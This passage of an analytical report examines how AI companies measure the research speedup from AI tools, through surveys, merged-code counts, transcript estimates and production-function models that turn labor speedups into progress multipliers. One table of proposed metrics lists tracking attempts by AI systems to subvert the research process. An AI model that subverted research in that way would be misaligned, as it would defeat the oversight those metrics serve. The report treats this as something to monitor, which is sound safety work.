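METR would like to repeat its survey with the same people, which would let it compare what each of them reports in March 2027 with what they predicted a year earlier. A repeated survey would also measure change better than Anthropic's series of polls, because the sample would stay the same. If people consistently overstate the benefit by half, their estimates for each year are wrong, but the estimated growth from one year to the next is right. That growth estimate would also be wrong if their bias changed, for instance because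 they got used to AI and forgot how long things took without it.

The question about giving up AI would also be more informative if it had real consequences. METR proposes taking away some respondents' AI tools for a month, with a probability they know in advance. It also proposes asking employers how much compensation they would need, since employers get most of the benefit, and asking people to value other tools in the same way. Someone who would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI might give a similar answer about email or a calendar, which would make the figure much less impressive.

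Many of METR's respondents complained of fatigue, and tired respondents are unlikely to think hard about what last month would have been like without AI, so a longer questionnaire is not necessarily better. A company that has only a few minutes of employees' time should probably ask one carefully defined question about value, let people write in any number, and use the remaining time to ask how they arrived at it.

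A company that runs a survey should publish the exact wording of its questions, the sample, the response rate and the spread of answers. Anthropic published most of this for its 2025 questionnaire, so outsiders can find its flaws and estimate how much they matter. When Anthropic first published the 4x figure for Mythos Preview, outsiders could only guess what the question had been.

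## Using code output, work logs and transcripts

AI companies already store much of what their researchers produce, including merged code, sessions with AI agents and logs of experiments. An analyst who uses these records doesn't have to trust anyone's memory or ask anyone to work without AI. But the records cover only work that people did with AI available, so the analyst still has to estimate what those people would have done without it.

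### Counting merged code

The best-known figure of this kind comes from *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic counted the lines of code it merged per engineer per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the earlier level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

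The eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it measures quantity rather than quality. AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. AI also makes it worthwhile to write code that nobody would have written by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of engineering, because by its own account the work would not have happened otherwise.

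Some evidence supports the figure. Anthropic does not reward staff for lines of code, so they have little reason to pad their output. Many also think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, though they considered it worse in late 2025.

The reported share of code written by AI depends on which code a company counts. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The company's published figure of more than 80% covers only lines that reached production and could be traced to Claude. The tracing has gaps, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools, so people probably typed much less than 20%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites similar claims from Google (75% of new code) and OpenAI (80%).

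They also collected data that doesn't depend on what companies choose to publish, from the public code of 224 organizations with AI projects. Among regular contributors, the median increase in code submitted between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 was 183%, or a factor of 2.8. For contributors with traceable AI use, it was 202%, only slightly more. Either many of the others used AI without leaving a trace, or something besides AI raised everyone's output. The data can't show which, because there is no group known to have worked without AI.

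Over the same period, the number of review comments per line of code fell to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use and to 46% for the rest. This is roughly what would happen if reviewers wrote as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code. The human attention available to check code apparently had not grown, even though output had.

### Why writing 90% of the code doesn't make research ten times faster

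Suppose a researcher used to spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week coding and 24 hours on everything else. AI now writes 90% of her code, and coding takes a tenth as long. The same week's work now takes 24 + 1.6 = 25.6 hours, a speedup of 1.56x. Even if coding took no time at all, the speedup could not exceed 40/24, or 1.67x, unless AI also helped with the other 24 hours of work.

This is an example of Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the original working time becomes *s* times faster, then

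speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Coding 2x faster | Coding 10x faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11x | 1.22x | 1.25x |
| 40% | 1.25x | 1.56x | 1.67x |
| 60% | 1.43x | 2.17x | 2.5x |
| 90% | 1.82x | 5.26x | 10x |

Only someone who spent 90% of their time coding could become ten times faster, and only if coding became instantaneous.

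The calculation also assumes that AI saves 90% of coding time when it writes 90% of the code, which overstates the savings because people still have to explain what they want, then read and test what they get. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code, and that its staff now generate more ideas and tools than it can pursue. If checking AI code adds four hours to the researcher's other work, her maximum speedup falls from 1.67x to 40/28, or 1.43x.

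Redwood Research reached a similar conclusion without a formula. It guessed that engineers whose AI tools wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. Anthropic's position in August 2026 was consistent with this. According to Benzinga, the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged production code, but in the same report it doubted that its research was going twice as fast.

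### What eight times as much code implies

Amdahl's law gives the limit on speedup for a fixed set of tasks, but researchers also take on new tasks when code takes less effort to produce. The extra code has some value, which Kwa tries to estimate.

His simplest model treats research output as a product of code and everything else:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output grows eightfold and nothing else changes, research output grows by a factor of 8^β. Kwa assumes β is 0.5, which gives 2.83x. For the researcher above, β is 0.4, which gives 2.3x. This is more than her Amdahl limit of 1.67x because, in this model, extra code is useful even without more of the other work.

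How useful it is depends on how well code can replace other work, which nobody knows. But Kwa found that the answer hardly matters:

| How well code replaces other work | Implied speedup of coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Implied gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Well | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will spend less time on it. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would have freed many hours for other work. If code is a good replacement, they will spend most of their time on it, so a smaller speedup is enough to explain the same output. The close agreement is partly luck, because the match is closest when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is close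 to that.

In the extreme case where extra code is worthless without a matching amount of other work, code output could not even have doubled. An eightfold increase therefore means that either the extra code has value or a line of code represents less work than it used to.

Kwa takes seriously the possibility that AI makes code wordier. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, its code output has grown 4.4-fold after adjusting for wordiness. In a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, the gain in research output is then between 1.84x and 2.08x.

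He doubts that wordiness can explain much more than this. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, so the later rise to 8 times did not come mainly from replacing human code with wordier AI code. But he concedes that code could become more bloated as people stop reading it.

Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, though he notes that others at METR disagree. The argument's weakest assumption is that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. If they write unnecessary code because directing agents is fun, the model overestimates the code's research value. Data on how Anthropic's researchers now spend their time would at least show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

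### Rating tasks by level of automation

Code is only one product of research. To cover the rest, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to reporting the results, and rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. O\*NET is a database that economists use to divide American jobs into tasks.

Anthropic uses the same scale for its R&D Automation Index, which it introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February.

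| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | Nothing | Levels 0 to 2 together: under 10% |
| 1. Marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | |
| 2. Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | |
| 3. Collaborates | Does large parts under close human direction | About 64% or more |
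| 4. Leads | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | About 26% |
| 5. Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

Epoch AI's researchers assigned their own ratings, which they call quite subjective, while Anthropic has Claude do the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the rating.

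A separate grader is sensible, but it may miss the same things the first model misses. The line between "collaborates" and "leads" also depends on how closely a person directed the work, which is hard to judge from documents. The company could test the ratings by having outsiders grade a sample by hand. It plans to let independent evaluators monitor metrics like this one.

The scale describes who does the work, not how long it takes, so even perfect ratings would not measure the speedup. An agent may lead the monitoring of a week-long training run without making the run any shorter. Conversely, a person who directs an agent closely may finish a task in a fifth of the time. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can also supervise and approve work at level 4 without understanding it, so some of the time saved may later be lost to unnoticed errors.

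### Logs of agents and experiments

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of tasks to sort the tokens (small pieces of text) that coding agents produced for its researchers. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. Token counts show where researchers use agents, but a long answer is not necessarily more useful than a short one.

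OpenAI also found that by mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labor. A day of agent time isn't equivalent to a day of human labor, because an agent can do a day's work in ten minutes or waste a day on a mistake. People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

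The number of experiments per experimenter is a closer measure of research progress. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute also grew significantly, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without AI assistance.

OpenAI researchers use an internal channel to ask other teams for technical support. Posts there declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. This suggests that agents were answering questions that researchers used to interrupt colleagues to ask. That benefit would not show up in a researcher's own code output.

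### Estimating time saved from transcripts

A transcript of a session with an AI system shows what someone asked for and what they got, so it reveals more about the task than a line count does. Usually, a language model reads the transcript, identifies what the person accomplished, and estimates how long a skilled person would have needed without AI. The analyst then estimates how long the person spent with AI, and divides the first time by the second to estimate the speedup.

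Anthropic used this approach on 100,000 conversations with its Claude chatbot, and had Claude estimate how long the work took with and without AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says* reports that work that would take about 90 minutes by hand was done roughly 80% faster. If that means the time fell by 80%, to about 18 minutes, the speed factor was 5x.

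To check the estimates, Anthropic tested Claude on software tasks for which it had both developers' own estimates and tracked working times. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates correlated with the tracked times at 0.46 to 0.48, compared with 0.67 for the developers' estimates. Claude could distinguish long tasks from short ones to some extent, but less well than people who knew the work. A correlation also doesn't show whether estimates are consistently too high or too low. If Claude doubled all its estimates of the time without AI and left its estimates of the time with AI unchanged, the correlation would stay the same but the calculated speedup would double.

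The biggest gap in chat transcripts is that they leave out work done outside the chat, including checking the answer. If a user finishes the 90-minute task in 18 minutes, then spends 20 minutes correcting the result, the speed factor is 90/38, or 2.4x instead of 5x. Some answers are also useless. Anthropic first calculated that gains like these could raise annual US labor productivity growth by as much as 1.8%. The Decoder reports that Anthropic later halved its forecast after analyzing how often Claude failed.

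Most of these users were not AI researchers. METR (2026) applied the method to people whose work is closer to AI R&D, using 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One language model summarized each transcript but kept the code changes. A second model judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to complete only those requests. METR told it to exclude failed and abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and fixes for trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

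To estimate the time spent with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person had typed a message. It counted each window once, even if the person was running several agents, which avoids the double counting that made hours hard to record in METR's second trial. But the method misses time spent without typing, such as half an hour of reading code, and this exaggerates the speedup. It also counts a message that takes five seconds as ten minutes.

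The estimated speed factors ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Running agents in parallel may increase output, or people may do it mostly on days when they have many easy or unimportant tasks.

METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones, most of them by the people who had done the work. The correlation was 0.83, but this does not show that METR's method was more accurate than Anthropic's, because the human figures were also guesses, not tracked times. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually too long. It tended to count a session as successful if the user left without complaining, and it estimated times for a general software engineer, who would be slower than a specialist. When METR asked several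 staff members how much faster Claude Code had made that day's work, all of them gave lower figures than the estimates from the transcripts.

METR therefore considers the results a soft upper bound. It asked one person about eight pull requests, and about 47% of the estimated time to do them by hand was for work that person would not have done without AI. If that work was worthless, a 4x speed factor would increase the value produced by only about 2.1x. Transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. In METR's example, a researcher who spends four hours coding at 4x speed and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of current tasks in eight hours, an overall speedup of 2.5x.

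METR suggests checking the method against a randomized trial. If analysts could predict a trial's measured speedup from its transcripts alone, companies could more confidently use transcripts where trials are no longer practical.

### What companies could record

A company could make all these estimates more useful by recording a few other things. Chan and colleagues propose a set of metrics to use together, since no single one tracks automation perfectly. Their suggestions cover oversight as well as speed:

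| What to record | Why it helps | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers, division of compute between uses, and share of R&D spending that goes to capital | Shows whether AI is replacing labor | Relatively straightforward |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and lists of what AI systems may do | Shows how much control people have handed over | Feasible starting points |
| How researchers spend their time | Shows which work AI has taken over and what people now do instead | Somewhat harder |
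| Attempts by AI systems to subvert the research process | Shows how much oversight the work needs | Somewhat harder |
| Reviews of defects and how people missed them | Shows whether oversight works | Hardest |

Companies may not want to publish some of these numbers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive ones confidentially and perhaps release only totals for the whole industry. Outside organizations could estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources, and build time-tracking software for companies.

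Bodkin and colleagues object that such metrics lag behind events and that there is no set threshold for when automation becomes too risky. They would add audits in which researchers explain their work to independent examiners without AI help. The objection is reasonable if the metrics are used as a safety check, but it matters less for measuring speed, because even late data would be valuable.

For that purpose, researchers' time is probably the most useful item on the list. Applying Amdahl's law requires knowing what share of their time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa had to assume. Most companies can no longer measure that share directly, but they can still record how much time researchers spend choosing experiments, reviewing code and waiting for results, before AI takes over more of that work too.

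## Converting a labor speedup into a progress multiplier

Forecasters convert a labor speedup into a progress multiplier using a production function, a formula from economics for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Here the inputs are researchers' labor and the chips they use for experiments.

Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research post questioning Anthropic's 4x survey result includes a short conversion of this kind. He first works out how much a labor speedup raises algorithmic progress with the supply of chips fixed, and then how much that raises the overall pace of progress.

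### Labor and chips

Greenblatt's formula, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is:

algorithmic progress = labor^*a* × compute^(1−*a*)

Each quantity is a multiple of what it would be without AI. "Labor" is the serial labor acceleration, "compute" is experiment compute, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much labor matters relative to chips. If AI speeds up the staff but the company has no more chips than before, compute equals 1 and the AI R&D progress multiplier is labor^*a*.

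If labor and compute both quadruple, progress becomes four times as fast, whatever the value of *a*. If only labor quadruples, the gain is smaller. Greenblatt thinks *a* is about 0.55, so a 4x labor speedup makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast. Each unit of labor then contributes a little over half as much as before, because compute hasn't grown with it.

The formula requires serial labor acceleration as its input, and other measures of uplift will give misleading answers. The hypothetical researcher who built dashboards had a speed uplift of 4x on her current tasks but a serial labor acceleration of only 1.75x. Using the speed uplift would give a multiplier of 2.1 instead of 1.4. Using parallel labor acceleration would also give too high a multiplier.

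Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula to explain why his estimate from Anthropic's code output looks much higher than the company's estimate of its research speedup. His simplest model gave a researcher uplift of 2.83x, which the formula converts to only a 1.77x gain in algorithmic progress. The two estimates may therefore be compatible, although Anthropic had not published how it made its estimate.

### When chips become the bottleneck

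Cobb-Douglas puts no upper limit on the progress multiplier. If staff worked a thousand times faster, the formula implies that they would improve algorithms 45 times faster with no extra chips. That is hard to believe if every good idea needs a large experiment. Greenblatt relies on the formula only for changes of less than about 30x and says the relationship might look quite different beyond that.

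A more general formula lets scarce chips hold research back more:

algorithmic progress = [*a* × labor^ρ + (1−*a*) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Economists call this a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. ρ (rho) is shorthand for the exponent. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, labor is a poor replacement for chips, and at 0 it cannot replace them at all, so faster staff with the same chips would achieve nothing extra.

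With *a* at 0.55 and no additional chips, the multipliers are:

| Labor speedup | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.25x | 1.24x | 1.22x |
| 4x | 2.14x | 2.02x | 1.70x |
| 12x | 3.92x | 3.24x | 2.02x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 24x | 2.22x |

The choice of σ makes almost no difference at a labor speedup of 1.5x, but it changes the progress multiplier by a factor of nearly two at 12x. For superhuman AI researchers, it determines whether progress becomes explosive or merely doubles. Data from a period of small speedups are therefore of little use for estimating σ. A company could fit its own history equally well with either formula and get completely different forecasts.

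Greenblatt expects the truth to be closer to Cobb-Douglas. Someone who thinks research is mostly waiting for big training runs would choose a lower σ.

### Adding training compute

The overall pace also includes growth in training compute, which AI assistance doesn't speed up. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to training compute, so:

overall pace = 2/3 × algorithmic progress + 1/3

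A 4x labor speedup makes algorithmic progress 2.15 times as fast, which raises the overall pace to about 1.75 times its old level. Doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic progress to run 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labor speedup of about 5.3x.

These results depend heavily on *a*. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. Each cell below gives the algorithmic multiplier under Cobb-Douglas, followed by the overall pace in parentheses:

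| Labor speedup | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.55 | *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.13x (1.09x) | 1.25x (1.17x) | 1.33x (1.22x) |
| 4x | 1.52x (1.34x) | 2.14x (1.76x) | 2.64x (2.09x) |
| 12x | 2.11x (1.74x) | 3.92x (2.95x) | 5.69x (4.13x) |
| Labor speedup that doubles the overall pace | 21x | 5.3x | 3.7x |

If Anthropic's staff were effectively working at four times their unaided speed, the overall pace of progress could be anywhere from a third faster to slightly more than twice as fast, depending on the exponent. The exponent matters about as much as the survey result. At Greenblatt's preferred exponent, raising the labor speedup from 1.5x to 4x increases the overall pace from 1.17x to 1.76x. That is a smaller change than going from the lowest exponent to the highest while the labor speedup stays at 4x.

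The share of progress that comes from algorithms is also uncertain. *AI 2027* puts it at about half. With that share and Greenblatt's exponent, a 4x labor speedup raises the overall pace of progress to only 1.57x, and doubling the pace requires a 7.4x labor speedup.

Figures from different stages of this calculation are easy to confuse. Kwa guesses that "overall R&D uplift" will reach 2x when researcher uplift reaches about 3.5x, while Greenblatt's figure is 5.3x. Kwa's figure is lower because it uses Greenblatt's formula without the adjustment for training compute. A labor speedup of about 3.5x would therefore double algorithmic progress but raise the overall pace to only 1.67 times its old level. Anthropic's safety threshold refers to the overall pace, so 5.3x is the better figure to compare with it.

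Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn about a similar mistake in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and stress that this is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With Greenblatt's constants, a 1.7x labor speedup would raise the overall pace by only about 23%, and reaching a 1.7x overall pace would take a 3.7x labor speedup.

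The algorithmic figure, outside the parentheses, is the useful one for a takeoff model, which already includes assumptions about training compute. Using the overall pace instead would count ordinary growth in chips twice.

### From measured progress back to labor

The same formulas work in reverse. Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and asks how large a speedup AI must be giving researchers to cause that.

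She reasons that if AI doubles overall progress through better algorithms alone, algorithmic progress must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, which sets *a* at 0.5. The labor speedup must then be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or roughly 4x to 9x.

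The lower end of this range corresponds to less than a doubling of overall progress. If algorithmic progress were twice as fast, overall progress would be 1.5 to 1.67 times as fast, depending on how much of it comes from algorithms. For AI to double overall progress, the comparable range is 6.3x to 9x, above Greenblatt's 5.3x.

This gap comes from small differences in the constants. Changing *a* from 0.55 to 0.5 raises Greenblatt's answer from 5.3x to 6.3x. Changing the share of progress due to algorithms from two thirds to a half, with *a* still at 0.55, raises it to 7.4x. Making both changes raises it to 9x.

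Cotra's final estimate is higher still, at about 10x, because she accounts for ideas getting harder to find over time. Greenblatt deliberately leaves this out because his formula describes progress at a single moment.

AI research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more researchers and buying more chips every year, which kept progress roughly steady. When AI speeds up progress, researchers use up the easy discoveries faster, but hiring continues at about its old rate. AI therefore has to provide a larger and larger labor speedup just to maintain the new pace.

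Cotra doesn't spell out the arithmetic for this last step, but a rough calculation shows that it can matter a lot. Suppose research effort (labor and experiment compute combined) has to grow by 60% a year to keep algorithmic progress steady, and AI makes that progress 2.5 times as fast for six months. The company has then made 15 months' worth of discoveries at the old pace, nine months more than it otherwise would have. This makes new ideas about 1.4 times as hard to find, so to keep up the 2.5x pace, AI has to multiply research effort by about 3.6 instead of 2.5. With Greenblatt's exponent, that takes a labor speedup of 10x instead of 5.3x.

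| Assumptions | Labor speedup needed for AI to double the overall pace |
|---|---|
| *a* = 0.55, two thirds of progress from algorithms (Greenblatt) | 5.3x |
| *a* = 0.5, two thirds from algorithms | 6.3x |
| *a* = 0.55, half from algorithms | 7.4x |
| *a* = 0.5, half from algorithms | 9x |
| Greenblatt's constants, after six months of faster progress | 10x |
| *a* = 0.5, half from algorithms, after six months of faster progress | 23x |

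The last row gives 23x without any extreme assumptions. The table supports Cotra's view that the multiplier could be substantially more or less than 10x. It also makes the close match with the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported less impressive, because reasonable constants could have matched almost any answer from about 5x to more than 20x.

If the 10x estimate is right, it is a very large gain. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup however many people it hired.

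The multiplier also depends on which pace without AI is used for comparison, because ideas get harder to find. In the six-month example, algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast as it was before AI. If the company gave up its AI tools today, it would progress at about 70% of its old pace, because the remaining problems are harder. Its progress with AI is therefore 3.6 times as fast as it would be without AI now. Under the definition in *AI 2027*, the multiplier is 3.6. Comparing this year's progress with last year's would give 2.5, which underestimates AI's contribution.

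### How much labor speedup would double progress?

In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress through staff productivity would take an uplift roughly ten times the one it observed. Its survey had found an uplift of about 4x, so the required uplift would be around 40x.

Greenblatt was very skeptical. He estimates about 5x, and as he understands the AI Futures Project's model, it would require about 8x. With his constants, a 40x labor speedup would make overall progress more than five times as fast. He suggested that Anthropic might be using its own, much less cautious model of AI progress to make decisions. If so, he wanted the company to publish the model, even informally, or let outsiders review it privately.

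The gap between 5x and 8x is minor, since a different share for algorithms nearly accounts for it. The gap between 8x and 40x is harder to explain, but some combinations of assumptions would explain it. If *a* is 0.3, the low end of what Greenblatt finds plausible, and half of progress comes from algorithms, doubling the overall pace takes a 39x labor speedup. Lowering σ to about 0.55 while keeping his other constants has a similar effect. Anthropic would then have to believe either that labor contributes much less than chips or that labor is a very poor replacement for them. Both are possible, but the company gave no argument for either.

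Greenblatt also suggests, more charitably, that Anthropic may have meant progress would double when its survey result reached 40x, without claiming that the survey measured serial labor acceleration. If employees were mostly reporting how much faster they finished their current tasks, the true labor speedup was lower than 4x and could still be well below 40x when the survey result reached 40x. That would make the statement more reasonable, but it would be about the survey result, so readers could infer little from it about how labor turns into progress.

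Greenblatt and Anthropic agreed at the time that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but for almost opposite reasons. Anthropic reported a large productivity gain and assumed that little of it would become faster progress. Greenblatt assumed that much more of any gain would become faster progress, but he guessed that the gain was only about 1.55x, which his formula converts to an overall pace of about 1.18x. Their disagreement matters most for interpreting future speedups. On Greenblatt's view, a labor speedup of about 5x should be cause for alarm, while on Anthropic's stated view it would still be far too small for that.

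Later events favor Greenblatt. According to Cotra, Anthropic announced in early November, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, that it might "imminently meet" its threshold. That threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the company's best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Staff were then reporting an uplift of about 12x, not 40x. These informal reports may not be comparable with the April survey, and other factors may have contributed to the acceleration. But if the reports and the survey measured roughly the same quantity, Anthropic's original estimate of the required uplift was probably several times too high.

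### What evidence there is for the constants

One way to estimate *a* is from a company's research budget. If Cobb-Douglas holds and the company divides its spending between people and chips to get the most research progress, *a* should equal the share spent on people. Such a company would buy more chips if the last dollar spent on them added more progress than the last dollar spent on staff. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) reports that labor accounts for about two thirds of R&D spending in US and OECD statistics. AI companies buy so many chips that their labor share is probably lower, which would suggest a lower *a*.

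This is a good reason for companies to publish how they divide their research spending. The calculation would need the cost of experiment compute alone, because chips used for final training runs belong in the other part of the formula. The calculation could be misleading when a company can't buy as many chips as it wants, or when it pays for chips it expects it won't need until later.

The *AI 2027* supplement estimates that a 30x labor speedup would make research about 7 times faster. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, this implies an *a* of about 0.57, almost the same as Greenblatt's 0.55. But the supplement's estimate rests on small informal polls, and Greenblatt describes his formula as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement may only show that people in the same circle share an intuition.

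It is also hard to tell from the history of AI how much progress came from researchers and how much from chips, because companies have added both at the same time. Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown, and find that software probably improved faster. They take this as evidence that AI systems that do research to improve themselves could overcome diminishing returns. But if growth in experiment compute caused much of the improvement, researchers alone would achieve less than this comparison suggests.

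#### Can labor replace chips?

Jones has the best-developed model of research bottlenecks. He treats research as many tasks and averages their outputs, giving extra weight to the weakest. The parameter θ (theta) sets how much extra weight they get. At θ = −1, which is equivalent to an elasticity σ of 0.5, research follows Amdahl's law.

In one of his examples, machines account for a third of research spending. If they became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times faster, even with laboratories moving the money they saved to other tasks. If AI did only half of those tasks, and microscopes and other equipment did the rest, infinitely good AI would make research at most 1.44 times faster.

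The share of human tasks that AI can take over matters much more in this model. If AI becomes infinitely good at the tasks it does but takes over only a quarter of what researchers now do, research can speed up by at most 4x. If it takes over 90%, the limit is 225x. To reach 10x, AI has to take over about half of human research tasks.

Jones supports his choice of θ with a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which the median θ was about −1. If the same figure applied to labor and chips in AI research, then with Greenblatt's other constants AI could speed up overall progress by at most about 1.8x without extra chips, however much it sped up researchers.

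But the study measured how the contributions of different people combine in a team, which may be very different from how researchers' work combines with computing power. A team with one bad coauthor may produce a bad paper, but a researcher who is short of compute can often learn something from a smaller experiment. Jones also expects the effect to vary by field. He thinks extremely capable AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but he expects a much smaller effect in fields like drug development, where experiments make up much of the work. AI research lies somewhere between these cases.

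Kwa also derives a lower limit of 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between code and a researcher's other work. He argues that if this elasticity were any lower, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would imply an implausibly large speedup in coding. The limit can't be used here because it has no bearing on whether researchers can replace chips.

Even a strong bottleneck may weaken over time. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can support more research later. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling the number of useful experiments researchers can run would speed up progress by a further 37%. These efficiency gains would help less if researchers could trust only experiments at the scale of the largest models, since those models keep growing.

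Companies are also buying more chips. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, which by itself would raise research effort by a factor of about 1.6. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52x, research effort would be 5.1 times as large, but the progress multiplier would be only 2. Some of the extra effort would offset ideas becoming harder to find.

#### Two explanations for the same acceleration

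The evidence from Anthropic doesn't show which formula is right. Suppose the 12x that staff reported is an accurate serial labor acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues are right that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt's basic formula would predict almost 3x from a 12x labor speedup, so something must be holding progress back.

Either a shortage of chips or ideas becoming harder to find could explain why a 12x labor speedup raises the overall pace to only about 1.7x. For a chip shortage, setting *a* to 0.55 and σ to 0.5 gives an overall pace of 1.68x. For harder-to-find ideas, a Cobb-Douglas function with equal exponents turns 12x labor into about 3.5x research effort, and the overall pace is 1.69x if ideas have become 1.7 times as hard to find.

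These explanations differ on how much better AI could still speed up progress. If chips are the bottleneck, Anthropic is already close to its limit of 1.8x, and even much better AI would add little until it had more chips or better ways to use them. If harder ideas are the cause, better AI could still speed up progress considerably. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the chip explanation. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how strong this finding is. Staff may also have overstated their speedup, in which case neither explanation is needed.

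Experiments could do more to settle this than another survey. Jones suggests deliberately varying the inputs to research tasks and observing how the results change. An AI company could give randomly chosen teams twice their usual compute for a few months and have reviewers compare the value of what each team learned. If Greenblatt's exponent is right, those teams should achieve about 1.37 times as much as the others. A gain of about 1.6x would point to an *a* near 0.3 and make Anthropic's estimate of 40x look much less strange. To learn about σ, the company would need to repeat the experiment as its AI tools improved. If extra chips became much more valuable as researchers got faster, that would indicate that labor is a poor substitute for compute.

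## Estimating AI's effect from the measured pace of progress

An analyst can also estimate AI's effect from the models researchers produce, without measuring the researchers' productivity. The analyst measures how fast models are improving, compares that pace with an earlier trend, and estimates how much of any speedup came from AI assistance. That part of the speedup is called the AI-attributable acceleration. This approach needs no formula for converting labor into progress, because the pace of improvement already reflects slow experiments, meetings and everything else that holds research back. But the last step is much harder than the first two, because many things besides AI assistance can make models improve faster.

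### How a capability index works

Few benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) stay useful for long, because early models score close to zero on hard ones and later models score close to 100% on easy ones. To compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, an analyst needs a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The index gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and uses them to predict the model's score:

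predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

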